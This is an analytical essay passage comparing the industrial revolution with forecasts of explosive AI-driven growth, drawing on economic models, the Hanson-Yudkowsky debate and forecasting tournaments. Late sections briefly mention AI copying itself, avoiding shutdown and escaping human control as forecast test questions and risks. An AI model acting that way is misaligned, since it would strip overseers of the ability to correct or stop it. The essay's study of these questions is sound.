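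So the second premise is false as a general claim, and lasting growth of income per head was the kind of change that someone could foresee without inventing anything. But this way of forecasting works best while knowledge keeps growing at a steady rate and having similar effects. A forecaster who extended the trend in watch prices would have predicted cheaper watches. To predict cotton mills, the forecaster would also have had to think of using the gears in a spinning machine, and Popper said nobody can foresee the content of such an idea. Counting patents has the same weakness. The number of English patents rose sharply during the industrial revolution, but the count gives Watt's engine the same weight as a nightcap patented in the same period for people with gout and rheumatism.

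## Does it show that much faster growth could come again?

The industrial revolution shows that growth can speed up far beyond anything people have experienced. But on its own it gives little reason to expect this to happen again soon. People who think AI could make the world economy grow by 20 or 30 percent a year usually also argue from causes. They say AI might free growth from the limited supply of workers, much as coal and steam helped free it from the limited supply of land.

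### The argument from incredulity

Many people dismiss forecasts of 20 percent growth because they lie so far outside experience. A common reply has four steps:

1. Growth of 20 percent a year looks absurd, because no rich country has ever sustained anything like it.
2. Growth of 1 percent a year, kept up for generations, would have looked just as absurd in 1700.
3. Anyone who dismissed it in 1700 would have been wrong.
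4. So the fact that a growth rate looks absurd today is only weak evidence against it.

Growth of 20 percent a year would be extreme. British income per head rose about two and a half times in the ninety years before the First World War, and at 20 percent a year the same rise would take five years. China grew by around 10 percent a year for decades, but it was catching up with richer countries, largely by using technology they already had.

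It is harder to say what someone in 1700 would have thought, because nobody measured growth then. But Gregory King expected England's population to take 600 years to double, so he probably would not have believed that incomes would one day double every 70 years.

The argument supports the conclusion that we shouldn't rule out a growth rate just because it looks absurd, but not that we should expect such growth. If we count the industrial revolution as the one success in the roughly 51 centuries since the first cities, Laplace's rule gives about a 4 percent chance of a comparable change in the next century.

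Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on explosive growth used history to argue that economists understand long-run growth too poorly to exclude another great acceleration. He also drew on history to make a stronger argument, that AI could restore the feedback between output and ideas that had sped up growth until about 1900. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that he tentatively gave a 30 percent chance that world output would grow by more than 30 percent a year at some point this century, provided that people develop sufficiently advanced AI. Nobody could get a figure that high from the precedent alone, so it depends on the argument about feedback. Garfinkel was more cautious, concluding in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that history gives less reason to expect a growth explosion than people might suppose.

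### Fifteen times a very small number

In *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* (2026), the economist Matt Clancy thinks even the modest argument relies too heavily on the precedent. He starts from the usual figures, in which British income per head grew by about 0.07 percent a year from 1252 to 1652 and by about 1.02 percent a year from 1850 to 1913. Growth became roughly fifteen times faster, and the same multiple today would turn growth of 2 percent a year into 30 percent.

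Clancy objects that at the start of the industrial revolution, single years with ten times the average growth were fairly common. Ten times 0.07 percent is only 0.7 percent, which one good harvest could bring. By Broadberry and Wallis's figures, about half of the years between 1700 and 1750 were good ones, and growth in them averaged forty times the old rate. Today, ten times the average would be about 20 percent, which rich countries almost never see. (Ireland reported about 25 percent in 2015, but mainly because multinational companies moved assets there on paper.)

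Most of this contrast comes from the early economy's low average growth, not from larger swings in its growth rate. If annual growth follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in both periods, an economy averaging 0.07 percent exceeds ten times its average in 45 percent of years, while one averaging 2 percent does so about once in 6,000 years.

Multiples of a number close to zero are also unreliable. Growth accelerated 34-fold if the medieval rate was 0.03 percent, as Crafts and Mills estimate, but only fivefold if it was 0.20 percent, as Broadberry and colleagues estimate. In Halperin's rough figures, growth rose tenfold around 1750, from 0.01 to 0.1 percent, and tenfold again around 1870, but then only doubled to reach the modern 2 percent.

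The acceleration looks small in percentage points. Growth rose by 0.95 points, and the same increase today would take a rich country from 2 percent to just under 3. *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think* (Rinehart, 2026) makes a similar comparison using total output. Britain's economy grew by 2.3 percent a year in its strongest period, in the mid-1800s, and the American economy grew by 2.2 percent a year from 2000 to 2025.

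The multiple also leaves out how long the change took. By Clancy's dates, the growth rate took about two centuries to rise fifteenfold, an increase of about 1.4 percent a year. At that pace, a growth rate of 2 percent now would reach 2.8 percent in 25 years and 20 percent in about 170. So this precedent gives no reason to expect explosive growth within the century, even if one accepts the fifteenfold figure.

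### Harvests, errors and recessions

Clancy prefers to compare the acceleration with how much growth varied from year to year. This amounts to

$$g_{\text{new}} = g_{\text{now}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{now}}}{\sigma_{\text{then}}}\,(1.02-0.07)$$

where g is growth in percent a year and σ is its standard deviation. With round numbers of 5 percentage points for early England, 4 points for a rich country today and current growth of 2 percent, the formula gives 2.76 percent. Clancy's own answer is about 2.8 percent, which would be a real improvement but is far from explosive.

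Harvests caused much of the variation in early England's growth. Wrigley points out that for most people before the industrial revolution, it made perfect sense to pray for daily bread. A wet summer could cut the country's income, and a normal one the next year would restore it. Errors in historians' estimates produce a similar pattern. If they underestimate output in 1623, growth appears too low that year and too high the year after. A yearly series assembled from scattered records must contain many such errors.

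If early growth would have varied by only 2.5 points without harvests and errors, and the modern figure needs no such correction, Clancy's method gives 3.5 percent instead of 2.8. The correction matters more over longer periods, because temporary shocks cancel out while lasting ones add up. When growth has a standard deviation of σ in a single year, its average over N years has a standard deviation of

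$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}} \;\text{ if every shock lasts}, \qquad \frac{\sigma}{N} \;\text{ if the next year reverses it}$$

The table shows how large the rise of 0.95 points looks by each measure, again with σ at 5 points.

| Years averaged | Standard deviations, if shocks last | Standard deviations, if shocks reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| 90 | 1.8 | 17 |

Nobody could have noticed the change from one year to the next, because it was only a fifth as large as the ordinary variation. The old economy could have produced ninety years of such growth through a fairly unusual run of luck if shocks to income were permanent, but almost never if they were temporary. Plague changed incomes for generations and most harvests did not, so the true odds are somewhere in between. Clancy is therefore right that one year of modern growth would have surprised nobody in 1700,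 but growth averaging 1 percent a year over ninety years should have surprised people.

However, a longer comparison doesn't support 20 percent either. If shocks fade equally quickly in both periods, the formula still gives about 2.8 percent. In the extreme case where all the early shocks faded and all the modern ones last, it gives about 9 percent, but this is unlikely, since American income per head returned to its old trend even after the Great Depression.

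The method is also a strange way to predict the effects of a technology. If central banks learned to make recessions half as severe, the formula would give half as much acceleration from AI, even though AI itself had not changed. Clancy's calculation is a good answer to anyone who multiplies today's growth by fifteen, but a forecaster of AI's effects has to ask what limits growth now and whether AI could remove that limit.

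### Land then, labour now

Land limited growth in Britain, but Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that its weight in production fell by almost half after 1760. *Explosive growth from substitution* applies the same idea to AI, with labour as the limit instead of land. It compares the decades of computing from 1970 to 2022 to the two centuries before steam, when towns and workshops grew but still depended on a fixed amount of land.

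The comparison implies that a new technology will change growth only if it replaces whatever is scarce. According to the essay, the invention of farming raised output about as much as the industrial revolution did, but left people just as dependent on land.

Erdil and Besiroglu, then researchers at Epoch AI, had already worked through the case for labour in 2023. They used a standard equation for output:

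$$Y = A\,L^{0.7}K^{0.3}$$

Here Y is output, A is productivity, L is the number of workers and K is capital, such as machines and buildings. If a country doubles its capital but not its workers, output rises by only 23 percent, because there are not enough people to run the new machines. If it doubles both, output doubles. Savings can pay for more machines within a year or two, but new workers take about twenty years to grow up. If an AI could do any worker's job, savings could pay for more labour as well.

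How fast the economy then grows depends on what each AI worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu took an estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second. At 2023 prices, hardware that fast cost about $15,000. If s is the share of output that a country saves and c is the cost of an AI worker in dollars, their assumptions imply

$$\text{growth} \approx 30\% \times \frac{s}{0.2}\times\left(\frac{15{,}000}{c}\right)^{0.7} - \text{depreciation}$$

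If each AI worker costs $15,000 and the savings rate is 20 percent, which is ordinary for a Western country, growth is 30 percent a year before depreciation. If chips and other equipment lose a tenth of their value each year, growth after depreciation is 20 percent. But if each AI worker costs $150,000, growth before depreciation is only 6 percent, which is too little to replace the equipment that wears out. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that depreciation would be far below 30 percent and that software could use the hardware as well as a brain would.

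This calculation holds productivity constant, but their other main argument lets it rise, because AI workers could also do research. From estimates of how much harder new ideas are becoming to find, they inferred that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent. If an economy doubles its machines, including its AI researchers, the machines alone double output, and the extra ideas raise that by 25 percent, to 2.5 times the original level. Since output more than doubles, the next doubling comes sooner, which is hyperbolic growth again. If doubling the machines raised output only 1.5 times, output would reach about 1.9 times its original level with the extra ideas included, and growth would slow.

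This is Kremer's feedback loop with machines in place of people. His version broke down when richer people stopped having larger families, but a richer economy could keep building more AI researchers. Erdil and Besiroglu think the same theory explains why the most advanced economies have never grown much faster than about 3 percent a year for long. In that theory, their growth depends on the number of people, which has never grown much faster than that either.

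They gave about even odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100. They cautioned against high confidence in that figure, because it relies on growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. They also thought regulation, or shortages of land, energy and equipment, could hold growth back.

### What nobody has measured

Britain's nearly flat rents were the clearest sign that it was escaping its dependence on land. The corresponding sign today would be a fall in labour's share of income, but *Explosive growth from substitution* finds that this share has not fallen much so far in the 2020s.

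A national figure might hide a change that has only just begun, as Britain's did when steam engines were still rare. The essay therefore suggests measuring how much labour goes into AI. An AI company pays its own staff, and its suppliers of chips, buildings and electricity pay chip designers, factory technicians, builders and power-plant workers. Adding up these wages would show how much of each dollar spent on AI pays for human work. If the share is large, AI can't grow much faster than the supply of people who build and run it, but if it is small and falling, AI is becoming independent of that supply. The essay's author knows of no serious attempt to estimate the share or how it is changing, although economists could study each part of the supply chain separately.

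Even a low figure would not show that much faster growth could come again, because AI would also have to provide most of what the economy produces. Otherwise, much of that output would still need people. Coal mainly replaced firewood and fodder, whereas people do a very wide range of jobs, including some, such as nursing, that they spend more on as they get richer.

The history gives another reason for caution. Steam could not relieve Britain's shortage of farmland, but Britain could buy grain abroad. If the whole world runs short of people for work that AI cannot do, it cannot hire them from elsewhere. The comparison with land is still much better evidence than the fifteenfold figure, because it explains why growth might speed up and offers something to measure along the way.

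### Conditions for double-digit growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept nearly all of this theory in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They write that AI's abilities are already exploding and that a textbook model can easily turn that into explosive growth. But they think growth above 10 percent is "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, though they say this is not a forecast. They were answering people such as Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay *Situational Awareness* mentions 30 percent or more.

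Moll and Imas advise people to decide how rich they expect a country to be in 15 years before working out the growth rate. A country that becomes twice as rich in that time grows by 4.7 percent a year, and one that becomes ten times as rich grows by 16.6 percent a year. Another 15 years at the higher rate would make the country a hundred times as rich as today.

A simple case shows how much work AI would have to take over. Suppose that making anything requires a fixed mix of tasks, that AI does a share x of them for nothing, and that people move to the rest. Output then rises to

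$$\frac{1}{1-x}$$

times its old level. To double output in 15 years, AI would have to take over half of all tasks. To raise it tenfold, AI would have to take over 90 percent, including many that happen in hospitals, on building sites and in people's homes. In practice, buyers could switch to whatever AI makes cheaply, which would help growth, while new equipment would cost money and take time to build.

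Moll and Imas list five conditions that must all hold for growth to reach double digits. Automation has to be fast and spread through the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on what machines make, rather than shift their money to land, scarce materials or human company. Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest in producing it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value. And AI has to automate research so thoroughly that technology advances explosively.

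The list makes double-digit growth look less likely than it should. In Erdil and Besiroglu's first calculation, growth reaches 30 percent with no technical progress, so automated research may not be necessary. The conditions also aren't independent, since an AI that could do nearly any job would probably be good at research too. But the point about spending is strong. If people spend their new wealth on things that still need human workers, the supply of those workers will limit growth, however capable AI becomes.

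Part of the disagreement is about dates. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, while Erdil and Besiroglu gave even odds for the whole century, so both pairs could be right. Moll and Imas have bet money that American income per head will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They would still win if growth reached 12 percent, so winning would not show that their baseline was right.

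### Three scenarios for 2030

Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* lets readers choose how capable AI becomes and how widely people use it, and calculates the effect on the American economy. The model treats each job as a bundle of tasks. In nursing, for example, AI leaves some tasks unchanged, helps with others, takes over a few and creates some new ones. Anthropic, which has an interest in how people see AI's prospects, presents three main scenarios as possibilities, not forecasts. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) gives the size of the economy in each, starting from about $31 trillion in January 2026. The last column shows the growth rates that the economist Diane Coyle quotes from the same work.

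| Scenario | Output in January 2030, $ trillion | Average growth over the four years, percent a year | Growth rate quoted by Coyle, percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 33.56 | 2.0 | |
| Modest | 34.10 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Substantial | 36.34 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| Extreme | 44.44 | 9.4 | 15.4 |

The two higher rates in the last column are well above the four-year averages, so they presumably describe growth near the end of the period. Moll and Imas's baseline is close to the substantial scenario. Only the extreme scenario reaches double digits, and its average is still below 10 percent.

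Anthropic expects unemployment to stay within its historical range unless growth is well over twice its normal rate. In the extreme scenario, nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones, according to NPR's report on the model (2026).

In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, Coyle (2026) doubts that AI will drive growth for long, even if it transforms the economy. She argues that the most important technologies become so cheap that people spend little on them. In the mid-nineteenth century, a worker needed about three hours to earn an hour of good reading light, but by the late twentieth century it took less than half a second. Electricity generation now makes up only about 2 percent of the British economy, and printing 0.5 percent. She expects AI's share to shrink in the same way, while the value of human relationships and handmade things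 rises.

Coyle's examples of printing and electricity are a serious problem for anyone who expects AI to become most of the economy. But each replaced a limited range of work, and its share of the economy shrank because people moved on to other things that still needed human labour. If AI could do most of those things too, the pattern might not repeat. Coyle thinks people will always want something from each other that machines can't provide. That is plausible, but these two histories can't show how much of their income people would spend on it.

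In July 2026, more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a joint statement about AI. According to 中财网's *200经济学家集体警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, they warned that AI could become extremely powerful within ten years and cause an economic change larger and much faster than the industrial revolution. They compared their position to driving in fog. They called for better data on where AI creates value and where it displaces workers, but did not endorse a particular policy.

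A change that large would not require explosive growth. At 4.5 percent a year, income per head would rise two and a half times in 21 years. Before the First World War, the same rise took Britain ninety years. So someone could sign the statement and still agree with Moll and Imas. The signatories wrote only that AI could bring such a change, which is the modest conclusion.

People who agree that much faster growth is possible still disagree about how likely it is. Those who work in AI generally forecast much faster growth than economists do. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups stayed far apart even when they had incentives to find common ground. It suggests that they may disagree less about AI than about what they assumed was normal before considering AI.

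## Should forecasts about AI start from precedent or from reasoning about causes?

Precedent is a good place to start as long as the causes behind it are still at work. People who forecast AI have disagreed since at least 2008 about whether they are. A 2022 forecasting tournament provided some evidence, because its skilled general forecasters underestimated AI progress by more than its experts did. But this doesn't show which group is right about economic growth.

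### Does a new cause break the pattern?

In late 2008 Robin Hanson, who describes history as a series of growth modes, debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in a long exchange of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly.

Hanson started from precedent. He counted four great changes (the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and thought another jump in growth might already be due.

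Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had not explained why these changes happened or whether the same causes were still operating. He pointed out that house prices had risen for a long time and then fallen without any deep change in what drives them. He argued that AI would bring a deep change, because farmers and mill owners had invented things with the same kind of brain, whereas an AI that could redesign itself would improve the inventor as well as the inventions.

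Yudkowsky thought the right method depended on the problem. Engineers who understand every part precisely can calculate something that has never happened, such as the path of the first moon rocket. Where a problem resembles many earlier ones and people tend to be too hopeful, past results are the better guide, as they were for Kahneman's textbook. But if the underlying causes have changed, people will only argue about which past cases are similar. In that situation, he recommended reasoning loosely about the new causes and accepting a conclusion only if the reasons strongly favor it.

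He gave the example of Moore's law, the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 2008 he wouldn't have bet against it lasting until 2015. But human engineers, thinking at human speed, had produced the trend. If minds a million times faster took over their work, progress should speed up, though he couldn't say by how much. Extending the trend unchanged past that point would assume that the engineers' speed had no effect on progress.

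Hanson replied that nobody can think about a new thing without using ideas developed for old ones. We use a hammer's length and weight to work out how hard it hits, and its colour and texture to judge it as a wall decoration. Neither pair of features is deeper than the other, and which is useful depends on the purpose. Economists had tested their ideas about innovation on many different cases, he argued, while Yudkowsky was relying on his own ideas, which few other people had tried.

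Hanson also pointed to the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a small group could race ahead by using its tools to make better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before most people had heard of them, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought this happened because a useful tool needs thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of makers and users. The industrial revolution fits this explanation well, since Britain depended on thousands of mechanics and often had its greatest success with inventions from other countries. Hanson also thought that the winners from industry were less dominant than those from the origin of life, mainly because information had become easier to copy.

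Yudkowsky's best answer was that deciding which cases belong together already requires a view about causes. Hanson had grouped humans, farming and industry because growth sped up each time. Yudkowsky asked whether Hanson really wanted to rest his forecast on that similarity. He himself compared AI to the first molecule that copied itself. Nothing in the previous nine billion years would have led anyone to expect a squirrel. Only someone who worked out where copying with occasional errors would lead could have foreseen one, and Yudkowsky admitted that he might not have managed it.

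In practice, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less than this suggests. Hanson gave a 25 to 50 percent chance that his series would not continue as before, and both men thought machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century. They disagreed most about whether a single AI, programmed directly rather than copied from a human brain, would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent, and Yudkowsky seemed to put it above 10 percent.

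Yudkowsky wondered whether trends or reasoning about causes had done better when the two disagreed, but he couldn't think of a historical case. The industrial revolution offers several, and neither method was right every time. Huygens correctly reasoned from the weight of the air that a general-purpose engine was possible, although nobody had ever had one. Ricardo thought the scarcity of land meant growth must end, but he was wrong, and English farms had already been overcoming that scarcity for two centuries. He too would have called the support for his conclusion lopsided. Yudkowsky's rule therefore protects a forecaster from weak arguments, but not from a strong argument that leaves out something important.

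### Choosing the past cases

A forecast from precedent depends on what the forecaster compares AI with. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky called the resulting argument "reference class tennis". One critic had dismissed the idea of rapidly self-improving AI by grouping it with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson had grouped it with great accelerations of growth, which made it look likely.

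In the comments on the "Conversation-Halter" post, Hanson protested that he had offered many arguments besides that one projection. He agreed that there is no sharp line between the two methods. He thought the main question was how well grounded a forecaster's concepts were, whichever method they came from.

Past accelerations of growth had suggested to Hanson that a great change was nearly due, but he later reached a very different forecast. According to AI Impacts, he came to think that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, partly because the AI boom then under way looked no different from earlier ones, which suggested that it would fade too. That comparison has proved a poor guide, since the boom went much further than any before it.

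In a 2021 post, "Taboo 'Outside View'", the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that people stop saying "outside view" and instead name the method they were using. The phrase had originally meant comparing a project with similar past projects, and there was good evidence that this improves forecasts. But people had also begun to use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several models, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. That evidence doesn't show that the other methods work.

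This advice also applies to the eighteenth century. King's population trend, Laplace's rule and Malthus's demand for signs all rely on the past, but they are different methods and can fail for different reasons.

In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with earlier technologies such as electricity. They expected AI to change the economy over decades. One of them said on the Limitless Podcast that after an invention, companies have to turn it into products, and users have to learn how to fit those products into their work. Finally, he said, businesses, laws and social norms have to adapt, which takes longest.

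Steam is a good example of such a delay, since it did little for national productivity until after 1830. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites Crafts's explanation that the industries that used steam early on were a small part of the economy. But Kishtainy also reports that computing and communications raised productivity much faster than early steam had, and thinks AI might do the same.

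This is a better precedent than a list of growth rates because it includes a reason for the delay. Firms have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology, and that takes a long time. The reason also suggests when the precedent would fail. A steam engine could drive a mill but could not design one, train the workers or find customers for the cloth. An AI that could do those jobs might shorten the delay, although it would not make courts, regulators or voters act faster.

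Kokotajlo disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how soon this could happen. He and several colleagues wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. The two groups looked for points of agreement in a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Kokotajlo's group still expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade, and possibly to reach superintelligence.

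### Five percent against twenty-five

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to settle disagreements like this by having people explain their reasoning to each other. From June to October 2022, it ran a tournament for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-range forecasts. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the experts came from various fields related to threats to humanity, although Asterisk Magazine describes them all as AI experts. The forecasts by AI experts therefore come from a group smaller than 80.

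For one question, participants estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. At that rate, the economy would double in five years. The median superforecaster began at 5 percent and the median AI expert at 25. The participants read each other's reasoning and could win rewards for correctly predicting the other group's answers, so they had good reason to understand it. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent while the AI experts' was still 25, so the gap between them had widened.

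The superforecasters' answers are close to an estimate based only on how often such changes have happened. Laplace's rule gives about a 4 percent chance per century of another change like the industrial revolution, or about 3 percent for the part of this century that remained in 2022. The superforecasters may not have reasoned this way, but a forecaster who starts from 3 percent needs a further reason to reach 25 percent, such as the argument that AI could do the work of people.

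In a follow-up in April and May 2023, the institute gave 22 people much longer to argue. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, explains that the subject was catastrophe, not growth, though Asterisk's essay treats the follow-up as a second attempt at the same dispute. The researchers asked participants for the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. They chose eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts who were worried about AI.

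The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the typical worried participant spent 31. Each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to the risk, not because of anything the sceptics had told them.

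Both groups thought that by 2100 AI would probably outperform people at the thinking involved in nearly all economically relevant work. The sceptics put the chance at 90 percent and the worried group at 88 percent. They disagreed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

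The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether testers would find that an AI could do dangerous things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The near-term economic effects of AI seemed unlikely to change many minds about catastrophe.

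Both groups used precedents, but different ones. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants thought about what happens when a more intelligent species arrives, as when humans reached new continents and most of the large mammals died out. They were also more willing to trust an argument with many steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting, and wanted to see the dangerous abilities demonstrated.

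### Why arguments moved so few people

The essay in Asterisk, by a sceptic of explosive growth, says the arguments about it are weak. It holds that people form their starting beliefs from a lifetime of evidence, almost none of it about AI, and that a weak argument shouldn't move them far. Its example is a 2026 growth model by the economists Jones and Tonetti. Growth in the model rises above 20 percent a year under some assumptions about AI and continues as usual under others, so a reader who doesn't already know which assumptions to believe can't learn that from the model.

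Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how this works. If p is someone's probability that explosive growth is coming,

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = K\times\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}$$

The strength of a piece of evidence, K, is how many times more likely we would be to see it if explosive growth were coming than if it were not. Evidence with a K of 2 should raise a forecast of 5 percent to 9.5 percent, and a forecast of 25 percent to 40 percent, so the two forecasters can agree on K and still give very different forecasts. To move from 5 percent to 25 percent, a superforecaster would need evidence with a K of more than 6.

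Starting beliefs therefore explain why the gap lasted, but not why it widened. The superforecasters halved their median, as if the debate were evidence with a K of about one half. The same update would have lowered the AI experts' median to 14 percent, but it didn't move. Medians are a crude summary of what individuals think, but the groups also seem to have disagreed about how good the arguments were.

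Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree about those effects mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. This gives the essay some support, since beliefs about how economies respond to new technology mostly predate today's AI. But such a belief can also come from studying how Britain adopted steam, so it isn't necessarily just a habit of mind.

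AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives more reason to hope that the disagreement can be settled. It compares forecasts in which AI adds between 0.1 and 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade, and traces the difference to three assumptions that people can already test. If that is right, the forecasts should converge as results arrive. Participants in the 2023 study expected little convergence from their own test questions, but those questions were about catastrophe, where there is much less to measure beforehand.

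### How the near-term forecasts scored

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. Three of these questions were about how well AI would do on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading long texts (QuALITY). A fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what happened.

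| Outcome | Superforecasters, percent | Experts, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts had given each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. Anyone who trusted the groups equally in 2022 should now trust the experts more on AI progress. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But rapid progress in the same kind of AI caused all four, so they are closer to a single result, and favour the experts by perhaps 2 or 4 to 1.

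Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, whereas the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

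The institute compared the participants' forecasts with two simple rules based on precedent, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no sign that it beat extending the trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly.

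These scores test the two methods only indirectly, because the institute compared groups of people and did not require the superforecasters to use precedent or the experts to reason from causes. An expert who expected high scores in mathematics might have had a theory of how the systems would improve, or might have followed the trend more closely. To compare the methods properly, the institute would have to assign them to forecasters at random and score their forecasts.

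We also can't learn much about growth from the scores. If an AI wins a gold medal in mathematics, the people who expected capable AI soon were right, but the economy might still take decades to make full use of it. The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and how worried they were about the long run. More of the questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance, and the experts gave it 9 percent.

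### Would foresight have helped?

Ben Garfinkel, who examined the ancient growth figures, has pointed out that someone in 1750 who correctly foresaw the industrial revolution would still not have known how to make it go better, at least for people living in 2000 or later. They could have tried to speed it up so that people would escape poverty sooner, or to slow it down so that governments had time to prepare, but nobody could have traced the effects of either choice over 250 years.

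This is persuasive over centuries but less so over decades, because some of the harms, such as the loss of work that Ricardo described, were visible at the time. Many hand-loom weavers, Kishtainy writes, ended up working 18 hours a day for collapsing wages. The weavers themselves had asked Parliament for a minimum wage, but the House of Commons turned them down in 1808. Better forecasts would have done little for the weavers unless people in power were willing to act on them.

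Kishtainy argues that governments can now influence technology in ways they could not in the early nineteenth century. They could, for example, encourage kinds of AI that create more work for teachers and nurses. If Kishtainy is right, foresight is more useful today than it was in 1750, though using it still requires knowing which policies would work.

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that people can predict the medium- or long-term effects of radical new technologies. In a March 2023 essay, reprinted by The Free Press as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, he argued that most Americans alive today have lived in a bubble "outside of history", without any truly radical change in technology. That is a good reason not to treat the past seventy years as normal. But Cowen also thought that nobody at the beginning of printing or of the fossil-fuel era had much idea of what they would bring, and that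 people can predict only the short-term effects of such technologies, and those imperfectly. He thought that people who keep arguing about AI come to feel they can see further, and grow more pessimistic as they do, because destroying things is easier than creating them. He favoured going ahead with AI.

Cowen is mostly right about fossil fuels, since none of the early writers who foresaw engines also foresaw rising incomes.

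The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in "MR Tries the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" (MR is Cowen's blog, *Marginal Revolution*). He accused Cowen of arguing that because nobody can tell what will happen, everything will be fine. If astronomers saw an enormous alien ship approaching, he wrote, nobody would know what it was going to do, but that would be no reason to stop worrying. Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't make an outcome safe, but his reply doesn't solve Garfinkel's problem, because someone who knows that a danger is possible may still not know how to reduce it.

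Another reply, *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk*, makes a stronger argument by separating a technology's long-term effects from its immediate failures. Engineers can predict that a particular design of nuclear reactor might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society. In 1679, eleven years before he proposed a steam engine, Papin built a pressure cooker and fitted it with a safety valve. He could know that a sealed pot of boiling water might burst without foreseeing railways. People who fear that an AI could escape human control are partly predicting how a machine might fail, and others can check some of that prediction by testing the machine.

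In September 2026, Cowen was still pressing people who worry about AI, this time for forecasts that an investor could use. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (Yglesias, 2026), the journalist Matthew Yglesias answered that they had given him very good advice, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They had correctly expected AI to become far more powerful, but its most enthusiastic supporters had expected the same thing. Profits from that advice therefore don't show who is right about the danger.
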